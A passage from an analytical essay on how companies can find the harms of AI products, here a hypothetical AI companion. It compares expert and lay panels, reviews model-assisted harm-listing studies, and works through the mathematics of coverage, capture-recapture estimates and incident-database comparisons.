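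This is good evidence that the groups disagree about how serious a harm is. It is weaker evidence that they find different harms, because everyone was looking at the same text. But in practice, judgments of seriousness affect which harms are found, because a tester who thinks a remark is harmless won't report it, and the harm never reaches the company's list.

In their own study, Kim and colleagues explored how 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities provoked a chatbot into showing prejudice. Many employers and even possible marriage partners look down on people from these universities, and the participants drew on the discrimination they had met to find prompts that worked. No outsiders tried the same task, so the study can't show that the participants found more than other testers would have.

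The study does reveal a problem with recruiting the people who know most. Participants reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, along with a greater sense of agency. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed certain symptoms of trauma, to avoid retraumatising anyone. That was the right decision, but a panel recruited this way will lack some of the people the harm has hurt most. The companion's maker would face the same problem with former users who had a breakdown after losing their companion, and should record whom it asked instead.

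### Arthritis patients and sheep farmers

Two cases from outside AI show more clearly how people with direct experience can correct experts, although neither was an experiment. In the early 1990s, rheumatologists agreed on a core set of outcomes to measure in trials of rheumatoid arthritis treatments. The set included tender and swollen joints, pain, physical function, signs of inflammation in the blood, and overall ratings by doctor and patient, but not fatigue.

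OMERACT, an international group that works on what rheumatology trials should measure, brought patients into its conference as participants in 2002. The patients told the researchers that fatigue was one of the things that mattered most to them. *Patient Perspective* (Kirwan and colleagues, 2007) reports that OMERACT then recommended that trials measure fatigue alongside the core set of outcomes whenever possible.

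Rheumatologists already knew that their patients got tired, and some had published research on it, but the patients led them to give it more weight. Until then, a drug could reduce swelling, leave people too exhausted to work, and still look like a success on every measure in the core set. A team assessing the companion could make a similar mistake if it tracked hours of use and complaints but never asked users whether they still enjoyed seeing their friends.

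The second case began in 1986, when rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government banned the sale of sheep from the affected farms and at first expected the ban to last three weeks, but some farms there remained under restrictions until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described their dealings with government scientists in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992).

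The scientists' early predictions relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which bind it. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, plants could still absorb it, so the sheep kept eating it. The farmers hadn't predicted this either. Continued measurements of caesium in the sheep revealed the mistake.

The farmers were right about how to run a hill farm. In one trial, scientists spread a clay mineral on the ground to bind the caesium and fenced sheep into different plots to compare the results. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences, and the scientists later abandoned the trial. Officials also advised farmers to keep their flocks on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but the farmers knew that this would use up grass they needed later in the year.

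In both cases, people had years of experience with the exact conditions the experts were generalising about, and knew something the experts' measurements and models left out. The farmers' warning could be checked within a season, and the patients had seats at the meeting where researchers decided what to measure. If the farmers and patients had only submitted written comments, the experts might never have acted on them.

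Some of this applies to AI. A woman who has talked to an AI companion every night for three years knows how it feels when an update changes its personality, and no developer can work that out from the code. The villagers in Togo who worried about relatives seeing their phone records had similar knowledge. But knowledge of an AI system can go out of date faster than knowledge of a Cumbrian hillside, because a supplier can replace a model overnight. The woman's experience may be little help in predicting the effects of a version that can spend her money. She also can't observe some of the harms that affect her, such as a breach of the company's backups.

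These two cases show that experience sometimes corrects experts, and that the corrections can matter a great deal. They don't show how often this happens, or that the next panel will produce a correction. People still talk about the cases because the patients and farmers turned out to be right. Consultations in which local people were mistaken, or told the experts what they already knew, lead to fewer famous papers.

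### Which harms the claim holds for

The claim is strongest for harms that people encounter in daily life with a product they already use, or one like it. This is a reason to choose members of a small panel for their exposure to the product. But the evidence comes mainly from the arthritis and farming cases, because none of these AI studies compared people chosen for long exposure with an expert team.

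There is also a good case for including the people whom stereotypes and insults target. They judge the same words more harshly than others do, and other people's tolerance is a poor guide to how much an insult hurts them. But it would be unwise to let one or two people speak for a whole group.

There is only weak evidence that a demographic mix of laypeople finds harms that experts miss. Such a group may well find some, but so would any additional group. Fröhling and colleagues' results count against the prejudice that ordinary people can think only about themselves while professionals see the effects on society. For the three products with figures for both groups, systemic risks made up the same share of the risks each group named.

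Specialists are more likely than a broader public to help find harms that are hidden from users, such as insecure storage, the treatment of data workers and the environmental impact of running the models. But they need to come from the right field. In Fröhling and colleagues' study, neither the agents nor the unaided experts and laypeople named any environmental risks. Waste from discarded electronics came up only in an interview about the toy. A company can add this kind of diversity by inviting people from other professions. Kim and colleagues mention earlier work in which medical professionals joined the red-teaming of healthcare AI and found clinical risks that the technical teams had overlooked.

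Very little of this evidence concerns catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or the loss of control over a powerful system. The four products in Fröhling and colleagues' study all offer personal support. In *Particip-AI*, 5.8% of participants mentioned human extinction as a result of misuse and 2.0% as a result of poor performance, but naming an outcome is much easier than explaining what would cause it. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so participants can't draw on the kind of experience that helped the farmers. Working out how one could happen probably requires people who understand viruses, computer networks or the training of AI models.

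A wider panel might still improve plans for responding once a harm occurs. A security specialist can work out how an AI could shut down a region's electricity, but a district nurse knows which of her patients depend on a machine at home, how long their batteries last, and who would have to drive to them when the phones stop working.

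## Using language models to search for harms

A company that hasn't recruited a district nurse, or hasn't thought to, can still ask a language model what might go wrong for her patients. Assessors mainly use models to list a product's possible harms, to simulate the people it could affect, or to suggest ideas to a human group that is running out of them. A poor suggestion does little damage in a workshop, where the group can ignore it, but much more if simulated people have replaced real ones.

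### Models that list harms

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an early tool of the same name, short for Anticipating Harms of AI. The tool starts with a grid in which each row is a stakeholder, such as a job applicant, and each column is a way the system can go wrong, such as rejecting a good candidate or accepting a bad one. It turns each cell into an unfinished sentence that puts the reader in the stakeholder's place and ends with "you may be harmed because". Crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 then complete the sentences.

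98 workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 answers about the possible harms of five uses of AI, from hiring to diagnosing disease. About 7% were nonsense or described no harm. For moderating social media posts, the workers covered about 14 kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3 about 13, and the two together about 18. But the combined list had roughly twice as many answers as either list alone, so doubling the number of workers might have produced some of the same gain.

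The grid is useful even without a model, because different mistakes harm people in different ways. The companion's assessors could have one column for failing to recognize that a user is suicidal, which could lead to the user's death, and another for alerting the family of a user who was joking, which could reveal a secret.

The drawback of AHA! is that it produces a lot to read. It gave about 800 answers per product, which would take almost seven hours to read at 30 seconds each. All nine responsible-AI professionals whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed, but some worried that teams would copy the answers instead of thinking, or would spend their time filtering a long list. Buçinca and colleagues therefore recommend the tool mainly as a second check, after a team has tried to identify harms itself.

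Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built Farsight, a tool that shows people possible harms while they write prompts for a language model. It displays news reports about related AI accidents and an editable tree of possible uses, stakeholders and harms. They had reason to raise harms at this stage, because in a preliminary study none of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts.

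In the main study, 42 people at Google first listed the harms of an email summariser without help. They then assessed a different product using either Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser without help. Those who had used Farsight became better at identifying harms on their own. Everyone had some kind of help in the middle round, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, few studies of such tools check what people can do without them afterwards, and a company should want its staff to notice harms even when they aren't using the tool.

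### Simulated stakeholders in a network

Zhou and colleagues had models play the stakeholders of a chatbot companion. They found the roles with the snowball search described earlier.

The program then links the roles. If the simulated user names a parent, a link runs from the user to the parent. The program removes weak links and breaks any loops so that information flows one way. A small-world network, which has tight clusters of related roles and a few links between clusters, worked best. Each role becomes an agent with its own instructions. In each round, an agent reads the risks from the agents that link to it and adds its own, while moderator agents remove duplicates.

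Finally, the program scores each agent by its position in the network and ranks each risk by the total score of the agents that raised it. One version counts an agent's links. Another uses betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. A parent who connects a family to a school would score highly. In a hypothetical example, if a parent with a score of 0.30 and a helpline manager with 0.20 both raise a risk, it gets 0.50 and ranks above one raised only by a product manager with 0.10.

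Betweenness, which scores people by how many of the paths between others run through them, is a poor guide to who could suffer most. It is used on the idea that people who stand between groups notice problems that neither group sees. But if a simulated father names his daughter and she names nobody, no path runs through her. Her score is zero, and a risk that only she raises goes to the bottom of the ranking.

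To evaluate the system, Zhou and colleagues used 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in eight workshops. Only 108 of these (44%) matched any output from the systems tested, which included a single model and a group of agents without a network. The 136 unmatched risks are a large gap, though the matching may have missed some pairs because it considered only the five most similar outputs for each risk.

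The quality scores cover only the 108 matched risks, so a system gets no credit for a risk that no practitioner thought of. On a five-point scale of novelty, the best network scored 3.48, the agents without a network 2.98 and the single model 2.32. These scores indicate how well each system recovered the practitioners' more original ideas, but can't show whether it found harms they had missed. For example, unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot received the top novelty rating, although the practitioners' list included a version of it.

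Finding more stakeholders seems to have contributed more to the improvement than how the program links them. With only five fixed roles, the small-world network scored 2.36 for novelty, about the same as the single model. Its score rose to 3.48 when the five roles could name others, and a random network with the same expanded set of roles scored 3.22.

### What the 11 teams can show

In Zhou and colleagues' Futures Wheel experiment, the six teams given the network's risks listed an average of 21.1 risks each, and the five given the practitioners' risks listed 15.6. This is a large difference, but because teammates influence each other, it rests on 11 team results rather than 40 individual ones. One team listing 12 extra risks would raise the average of a six-team group by two.

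Eleven teams can still provide useful evidence. If each of the six network teams had listed more risks than any of the five others, the probability of that split arising by chance would be 1 in 462. But Zhou and colleagues report averages for the teams without a significance test, so readers can't tell how consistent the difference was. Nobody rated the plausibility of the teams' risks either, and some of the extra ones may have been weak.

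Even a consistent difference could have several causes. The practitioners' list included vague entries such as "Possibilities of scams", while the network's list had more plain sentences about someone coming to harm, for example by misunderstanding advice about medication. The clearer writing alone might have given the teams using the network's list more to build on. No team received a list from a single model, so the experiment can't show that the network was necessary, and no team worked without a list for comparison.

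### AI help during a workshop

Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 participants. Six workshops were about a chatbot companion, and four were about software that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants. In half of the workshops on each product, participants had an AI assistant that used GPT-4.1. It appeared beside a shared digital whiteboard, where it could give hints, suggest or refine entries, group similar ones and look up real AI accidents.

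Five raters scored each benefit, risk and mitigation (a measure to reduce a risk) on how plausible, probable and novel it was, whether it was specific to the product, and how easy it was to engage with or apply. They also rated the size of each benefit, the severity of each risk and the effectiveness of each mitigation.

| | Companion, with AI | Companion, without AI | Kidney software, with AI | Kidney software, without AI |
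|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Novelty of risks (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

When assessing the companion, teams with AI listed 48% more entries overall. Raters found the risks these teams listed more plausible, probable and severe, but no more novel or specific to the product. The number of benefits listed more than doubled while the number of risks rose by only 20%, so the 48% figure exaggerates how much the AI added to the search for harms. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks people thought of themselves tended to concern society and the long term, while those the AI suggested were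 mostly about what the model could or couldn't do.

Most scores for the kidney software barely changed with AI help, and Govers and colleagues conclude that AI improved results for the general product but not for this specialised one. But raters did find the AI-assisted teams' risks more specific to the product and their mitigations more effective, and those teams listed twice as many mitigations. The study reports a 22% overall increase in entries, but the counts in its table show a 41% increase.

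The kidney result may also depend on who took part. The study's table of participants lists nobody from health or life sciences in the kidney workshops, and the raters worked in law or AI engineering. A transplant nurse might have developed a vague suggestion into a description of a serious risk, or seen at once that the suggestion was wrong. There were also only four kidney workshops, two with AI and two without, so one unusual group could have changed the result. The companion comparison was only slightly larger, with three of each.

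Participants who assessed the companion with AI help also reported feeling less anxious (1.77 on a five-point scale, against 2.47 without it) and more confident about assessing risks (3.80 against 3.03). They were more comfortable with using the companion or recommending it to friends and family (2.74 against 1.97). Govers and colleagues count all of these as improvements, but a company should be wary of the last one. The AI help did not make the companion safer, and an assistant that lengthens the list of benefits more than the list of risks could make assessors too willing to approve a launch.

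They advise using AI less at the start and more towards the end. People should first write down their own ideas, with the AI giving short hints only when the group is stuck. When the group starts sorting its entries, the AI can cluster them, spot duplicates and point out neglected themes. When the group is choosing mitigations, the AI can propose complete solutions or unlikely ideas to discuss. An earlier version of the assistant posted its own ideas every few minutes, and participants called it intrusive and "patronising".

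The advice to bring in the assistant late comes from observing and questioning participants, as no experiment compared early help with late help. It is still sensible, because an early list can easily steer a group. But late help also has a risk, because teams often turned to the assistant when time was short, and one participant said people then became "less critical of what the tool said". Organisers should leave time to check whatever the AI adds in the last ten minutes.

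### Stories instead of lists

A model can also prompt people with stories. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to describe good and bad uses of AI healthcare products, including a system that constantly listens in on older people with dementia. Fifteen began after a short tutorial. Another 15 also read two AI-written stories first, one in which the product helped someone and one in which it did harm. The last 15 explored such stories in a 15-minute discussion with simulated experts.

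The three groups named similar numbers of harms (62, 69 and 68), but the kinds of harm differed. Zhao and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy, H, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. The "spread" shown here is 2^H, the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy. They also repeated the study with 150 simulated participants, 50 in each group.

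| Preparation | Types of harm named by people | Share in the three commonest types | Spread, people | Spread, simulated participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial only | 7 | 79% | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Tutorial and stories | 10 | 61% | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Tutorial, stories and discussion | 17 | 43% | 13.0 | 8.9 |

Reading the stories seems to have helped people look beyond privacy, health and poor service. Only the discussion group named all 17 types of harm, though the abstract reports this result for people who engaged with stories. That group had extra time, and the simulated experts may have mentioned some of the harms themselves. Four of the 17 types came up only once, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, so another coder might have counted fewer types. The list of 17 is also incomplete, since the study's own table of possible harms has 21, including environmental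 harm, which is missing from the results.

The simulated participants' similar pattern, which Zhao and colleagues consider supporting evidence, is weak support because the model had the same stories and discussion in its instructions and could repeat them. The more useful finding is that simulated participants gave less varied answers than people did under every condition, although there were over three times as many simulated participants as people.

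### The case for and against simulated stakeholders

The best argument for simulated stakeholders is that they let a company consider many perspectives at little cost. It can question 50 roles about ten possible mistakes overnight, including roles that would be unsafe or difficult to recruit, such as a user in crisis. In Fröhling and colleagues' study, six agents listed more risks than six unaided people did. Simulation can also help a company decide whom to recruit. Zhou and colleagues suggest that if a simulated mental health advocate proves central to finding severe risks, the company has a reason to pay to find a real one.

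Agreement among 50 agents running on one model is weak evidence that a risk is real or common, because the agents share the same training and many of the same blind spots. How the designers instruct and link the agents also affects what every agent produces.

Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated stakeholders may be "algorithmic caricatures" of marginalised groups. A simulated pensioner might complain only about small buttons, while a real one worries that his son will read his conversations. The stereotype is worse than leaving pensioners out, because the company may believe it has covered them. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions intended to reduce stereotyping, but left measuring its effects to future work.

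Models also miss details that nobody has written down. A woman who gave up her AI companion after three years may never have told anyone what the first week was like. Newer models should produce better lists of harms than GPT-3 or GPT-4.1 did, but they can only guess at an experience that left no record, and the assessor may not be able to tell which parts are guesses.

Better models can't give simulated stakeholders the authority of real ones. A simulated widower can't agree to let the company keep his secrets, and he can't complain when it breaks a promise. A company that reports consulting 200 stakeholders, all of them simulated, has consulted nobody. Zhou and colleagues say their tool should not replace participation by real people, and that companies must not give its output to auditors or regulators as a substitute for stakeholder evidence.

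These objections matter less when the assessor uses the model only to find things to investigate. If it generates the idea that a helpline will get more calls whenever the app is down, the assessor can check by phoning a helpline, so it doesn't matter that the idea came from a model. But if it generates the claim that most widowers would accept having their conversations stored, the assessor can check this only by asking widowers.

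### Before a human panel, or instead of one

To justify using simulated stakeholders before consulting a human panel, a company needs to know that the simulation adds valid harms to the list its staff have already written and doesn't reduce what the panel contributes. The interviews about AHA! offer some support for the first point, at least for model-written lists, but none of these studies properly tests the second.

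The companion's maker could test whether seeing the simulated stakeholders' list of risks keeps panels from finding other harms. It would run several similar panels and show the list to half of them after they completed the first ring of a Futures Wheel. The other half would never see it. Raters would then count the valid harms from each panel that were not on the list. If the panels that saw the list found about as many as the others, showing it would have done little damage.

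Until someone runs such a test, the company can limit the damage by having its staff write their own list before the model suggests additional roles and harms. The company uses the roles to decide whom to invite, and shows the panel the harms only after the panel has finished its first ring. If the model adds nothing useful, the company has lost little.

Replacing the panel would require much stronger evidence. Researchers would have to compare simulated stakeholders with panels of people chosen for their exposure to the product, across several products and with blind ratings, and find that the panels added almost no valid, serious harms to the simulated list. Current results are evidence against replacement. More than half of the practitioners' risks in Zhou and colleagues' study matched no system's output, and the specialists in Fröhling and colleagues' study added 19 risks that the agents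 had missed.

Newer models might do better, so these comparisons are worth repeating. But even a clear success would justify replacing the panel only for finding harms. The company would still have to ask real users and relatives what they would accept, such as whether the companion may remember what a father says about his daughter.

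## Estimating what an assessment has missed

The companion's maker now has a list of harms from its staff, a language model and a panel, and wants to know how many are missing. The company can estimate its coverage, the share of all relevant harms that are on the list, from how often different people notice the same ones. After the companion has been on sale for a year or two, the company can also compare the list with what happened.

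### How coverage grows with the number of people

Suppose each person who assesses the companion has a 30% chance of noticing that thieves could steal its stored conversations. One person misses this harm with probability 0.7. If people work independently, two people both miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so there is a 51% chance that at least one of them notices. In general, if each person notices a harm with probability *p*, the probability that *n* people find it is

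1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 30% chance of noticing a harm (*p* = 0.3), at least one of three people will notice it 66% of the time, one of five 83% and one of ten 97%. If there are 40 harms, all equally easy to notice, ten people should find about 39 of them. Each extra person adds less than the one before, because more of what they notice is already on the list.

Researchers have used this formula to plan usability tests, which look for design faults in software. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies in which users tried out an interface or evaluators inspected one. On average, *p* was 0.31, at which five people would find 84% of the faults. But *p* ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 across the studies, and five people would find 47% of the faults at the lowest value and 99% at the highest.

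Some of this variation depends on the evaluator's expertise. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, reports that usability specialists found more faults than non-specialists, and that specialists who also knew the kind of interface found the most. For a telephone banking system, Nielsen and Landauer report that non-specialists each found 22% of the known faults on average, specialists 41%, and those who also knew the interface type 60%.

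An assessor therefore can't just borrow the figure of 0.31 from usability testing. An interface fault already exists, and a tester can watch someone struggle with it, while most harms from an unreleased companion have yet to happen. The formula also requires people to work independently. If the first speaker in a workshop talks about privacy, the next three may do the same, and four people will have found little more than one would. The formula fits the lists people write in silence before the discussion much better than the discussion itself.

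### A panel of experts and affected people

Some harms are also easier to notice than others, and this can make a mixed panel better than a panel of experts alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the companion could cause 40 harms. Thirty are ordinary harms, such as insecure storage. An expert notices each of these with probability 0.3, and an affected person with probability 0.1. The other ten are experiential, meaning that people mostly learn about them by living with a companion or with someone who uses one. An expert notices each of these with probability 0.02, and an affected person with probability 0.25.

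For ten experts, the expected number of harms found is

30 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) + 10 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 29.2 + 1.8 = 31.0

For six experts and four affected people, a harm stays off the list only if all ten miss it, so the expected number is

30 × (1 − 0.7⁶ × 0.9⁴) + 10 × (1 − 0.98⁶ × 0.75⁴) ≈ 27.7 + 7.2 = 34.9

| Panel of ten | Ordinary harms found (of 30) | Experiential harms found (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
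| Ten experts | 29.2 | 1.8 | 31.0 |
| Eight experts, two affected people | 28.6 | 5.2 | 33.8 |
| Six experts, four affected people | 27.7 | 7.2 | 34.9 |
| Six experts, four affected people who notice experiential harms no more often than experts do | 27.7 | 1.8 | 29.5 |

The mixed panel finds about four more harms. Even 20 experts would find only about 33 harms, and it would take 34 experts to match the mixed panel of ten. Inviting more experts helps little because the experts have already found nearly all the ordinary harms, and each new expert is unlikely to notice the rest. If the company already has ten experts, another expert would find 0.4 more harms on average, while an affected person would find 2.1 more.

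With these numbers, the best panel of ten has four or five affected people, and the rest are experts. Ten affected people would find about 29 harms, two fewer than ten experts would, because they would miss about a third of the ordinary ones.

The last row of the table shows that the gain depends entirely on what the affected people know. If they notice each experiential harm only 2% of the time, as the experts do, the mixed panel finds 1.5 fewer harms than ten experts. The panel breaks even if they notice each one about 7% of the time. Someone who has used a companion for three years might easily exceed that rate, but a week of use might not be enough to reach it. The example shows how a mixed panel could do better, but it isn't evidence that one will, because the experiments that compared groups didn't measure these probabilities.

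The calculation also weights every harm equally, but one severe ordinary harm that the mixed panel misses could matter more than all the extra harms it finds.

Assessors who use a single average for *p* will overestimate their coverage. Across all 40 harms, an expert's average chance of noticing one is 0.23. With that average, the formula predicts that ten experts will find 37 harms, but they find 31, because the 40 include some that almost no expert notices.

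### Whether diversity can beat ability

Supporters of diverse teams often cite a more general mathematical result. Hong and Page (2004) set it out in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated teams searching for the best of 2,000 possible solutions to a problem, represented as points around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward by one of them whenever this led to a higher value. When one solver got stuck, the next continued from the same point, until nobody could improve the result.

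Over 50 trials, ten solvers picked at random reached an average value of 94.53, while the ten with the best individual scores reached 92.56. The best solvers had similar step lengths, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, under four conditions, a large enough group of solvers picked at random will beat an equally large group of top performers picked from a much bigger pool. The conditions are that no solver ever makes a solution worse, no solver always finds the best solution, every solution except the best can be improved by at least one solver, and one solver is the best on average.

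Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value, and that it is trivial once corrected. In Thompson's example, each throw of a die picks one of six solvers, so the same one can be picked many times. After 50 throws, the group almost certainly includes all six, who together always find the best solution. After 10,000 throws, the 50 top performers among those picked are almost certainly all copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck and gets no help from the copies. It isn't surprising that all six solvers do better than the best one alone, and a company can't hire 50 copies of one applicant.

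Thompson also reran the simulation with groups that had the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure. They all did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so Thompson credits the random groups' success to randomness rather than diversity. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* rejects this conclusion and argues that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) points out that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity.

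Thompson's argument about randomness is therefore weak, but the objection about copies still seems right for anyone choosing a real panel. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) removes the copies, changes some other assumptions and proves a similar theorem in which ability beats diversity.

Grim and colleagues found another problem with applying the result to experts. When they repeated the simulation, random groups won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But the values around the circle were random, so a solver who did well on one circle was no more likely to do well on the next, and the "best" solvers were just lucky. When they made neighbouring points more alike, skill carried over from one problem to another, and groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups. The companion's security specialists probably have this kind of skill, since someone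 who has found weaknesses in one chatbot is likely to find them in another.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* sensibly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does.

Searching for harms is also a different task, because the team can list everything that any member notices instead of agreeing on one best answer. But both results depend on assumptions about what people can do. Hong and Page assume that someone can always improve on a solution that isn't the best, and the mixed-panel example assumes that affected people notice a quarter of the experiential harms. A company has to find out whether these assumptions hold for the people it invites.

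Hong and Page's model covers only differences in how people approach a problem, which they distinguish from differences in identity, such as ethnicity or age. The two may be correlated, but six developers of different ages and ethnicities who trained in the same department could still all get stuck at the same point in a problem.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. An assessor can use this method, called capture-recapture, on lists of harms.

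Suppose one panel finds 30 valid harms from the companion. A second panel works separately and finds 24, of which 18 are also on the first list. The second panel has found 18 of the first panel's 30 harms, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the harms, then 24 is 60% of the total, and the total is 40. As a formula,

total = (first list × second list) ÷ harms on both = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the panels found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different harms, which suggests that four are still missing.

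Nielsen and Landauer use a slightly different method to estimate the total from two evaluations, which treats both as equally good. The two panels' lists average 27 harms and the combined list has 36, so the chance that one panel finds a given harm is 2 − 36 ÷ 27, or about 0.67. The estimated total is then 27 ÷ 0.67, or about 40.5, which is almost the same answer.

The estimate depends heavily on how the assessors match the entries. If a stricter matching rule leaves only 15 harms on both lists, the estimated total rises to 48, and the estimated number missing from both lists rises from four to nine. Invalid entries also inflate the estimate. If the first panel adds six far-fetched harms that the second panel doesn't list, the estimated total again rises to 48, although the companion is no more harmful. The assessors should therefore finish matching entries and removing invalid ones before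 they calculate anything.

Small groups also give unstable estimates. When Nielsen and Landauer estimated the number of faults from four people's results, the estimates had a standard deviation of 21% of the number observed. With six people, it fell to 9%. For a total of about 40 harms, the standard deviation would be roughly eight harms with four people and four with six, so an estimate that four harms are missing could easily be wrong by more than four.

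The number of harms that only one person mentioned is a simpler warning sign. In one of the usability studies, 15 people found 145 faults in a set of office programs, but 76 of these were each found by only one person. When so many faults are found only once, the group has probably missed others. The model's estimate of the total was 166, which implies that 21 were still missing.

### Shared blind spots

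Capture-recapture gives too low a total when both panels overlook the same harms. Suppose the companion could cause ten more harms that nobody on either panel could have noticed. The lists would still have 30 and 24 entries, with 18 in common, so the estimate would still be 40. The true total would be 50, and the panels would have missed 14 harms instead of the estimated four.

The estimate can also be too low when some harms are much harder to notice than others. In the mixed-panel example, suppose the company splits its ten experts into two panels of five. Each panel would find about 26 of the 40 harms, and about 21 would be on both lists. The estimated total would be 26 × 26 ÷ 21, or about 32. Together the panels would have found 31, so the company might conclude that it had missed only one harm when it had missed nine. The lists would overlap so much because both panels would find the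 ordinary harms and miss most of the experiential ones.

Panels with opposite strengths can cause the reverse error, an overestimate. Five experts would find about 26 harms and five affected people about 20, with 11 in common. The estimate would then be about 47, which is seven too many. The panels would overlap little because they notice different things, and a small overlap raises the formula's estimate of the total.

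The company should still prefer two unlike panels, because together they would find 35 harms instead of 31. But it shouldn't give the estimate to its managers as a precise count. If two similar panels overlap so little that the estimate is 20 missing harms, the company should keep looking. It learns much less if they overlap almost completely, because they may share the same blind spots.

### Comparing expected risks with recorded incidents

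After release, assessors can look for blind spots by comparing what people expected with what happened. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) did this for AI in general in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected about 460,000 model cards, documents describing AI models, from Hugging Face, where developers share models. They compared the risks developers mentioned with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines researchers' lists, and compared both with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports.

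| Category | Share of recorded incidents | Share of researchers' risks | Share of developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | Under 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%). These categories also made up about half of the incidents, so their concerns were reasonable. But developers rarely mentioned people using AI to hurt others. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts overlook such harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. The companion's developers might likewise test whether it gives bad advice without considering whether a controlling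 husband could use its memory to spy on his wife.

The shares don't measure the proportion of actual harms that someone foresaw (the hit rate). Suppose two of the 50 risks in the companion's register (4%) concern malicious use, namely blackmail and spying by partners. If both occur and no other malicious use does, the assessors have foreseen all the malicious use. Another register might have 11 of its 50 entries (22%) on malicious use, matching the share of incidents, yet include neither blackmail nor spying by partners.

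The three sources also cover different things. Most of the models on Hugging Face process language, while the incidents include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent and injured workers. The developer of a translation model couldn't be expected to mention that risk. Not all the risks that developers and researchers described were predictions, because many of the incidents had already happened when they wrote.

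Repeated text affects the developers' figures. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections contained no real information about risks, and 96% were exact copies of others. Rao and colleagues counted every mention, so a paragraph that hundreds of developers copied counts hundreds of times. The counts measure how common each warning is on the website, but they are weak evidence of how many developers thought about each risk.

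How the risks were sorted may explain some of the smaller gaps. The language model GPT-4o sorted the incidents and the developers' risks, while people sorted the researchers' risks. In a test on risks that people had already sorted, GPT-4o agreed with them 83% of the time, but it put 32 risks under malicious use that they had put elsewhere. Rao and colleagues reasonably reply that the categories overlap, but the difference in sorting could still account for part of the gap between 22% of incidents and 17% of researchers' risks. It wouldn't explain the gap between 22% and the developers' 4%, because GPT-4o sorted both.

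An incident database built from news reports will also undercount slow harms. A scam has a victim, a date and often a police report, so a journalist can write about it. If a father talks to his AI companion a little more each month and rings his daughter a little less, nothing newsworthy happens on any one day. The same is true when a town gradually loses its clubs, or when workers lose skills they no longer practise.

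Rao and colleagues make this point about the low share of socioeconomic harms among incidents, and see the researchers' 18% as forward-looking. They may be right, but the same gap would appear if researchers worried too much about harms that never came, and the database can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The companion's assessors shouldn't dismiss dependence as a risk just because overreliance and loss of agency make up 2% of recorded incidents.

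### Harms that people describe online

People often complain online about harms that no newspaper has covered. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used such complaints to build a list of AI harms without starting from experts' categories. A language model screened 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 and selected 575,000 as being about harm from AI. It summarised each selected post, picked out the main concepts, merged similar ones in stages, and arranged the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

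Rowe and colleagues compared their list of harms with the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository. Their list fully covered 13, partly covered eight and left out three, including the concentration of power. It also included some harms missing from the MIT list, such as unfair treatment of gig workers by the software that sets their pay.

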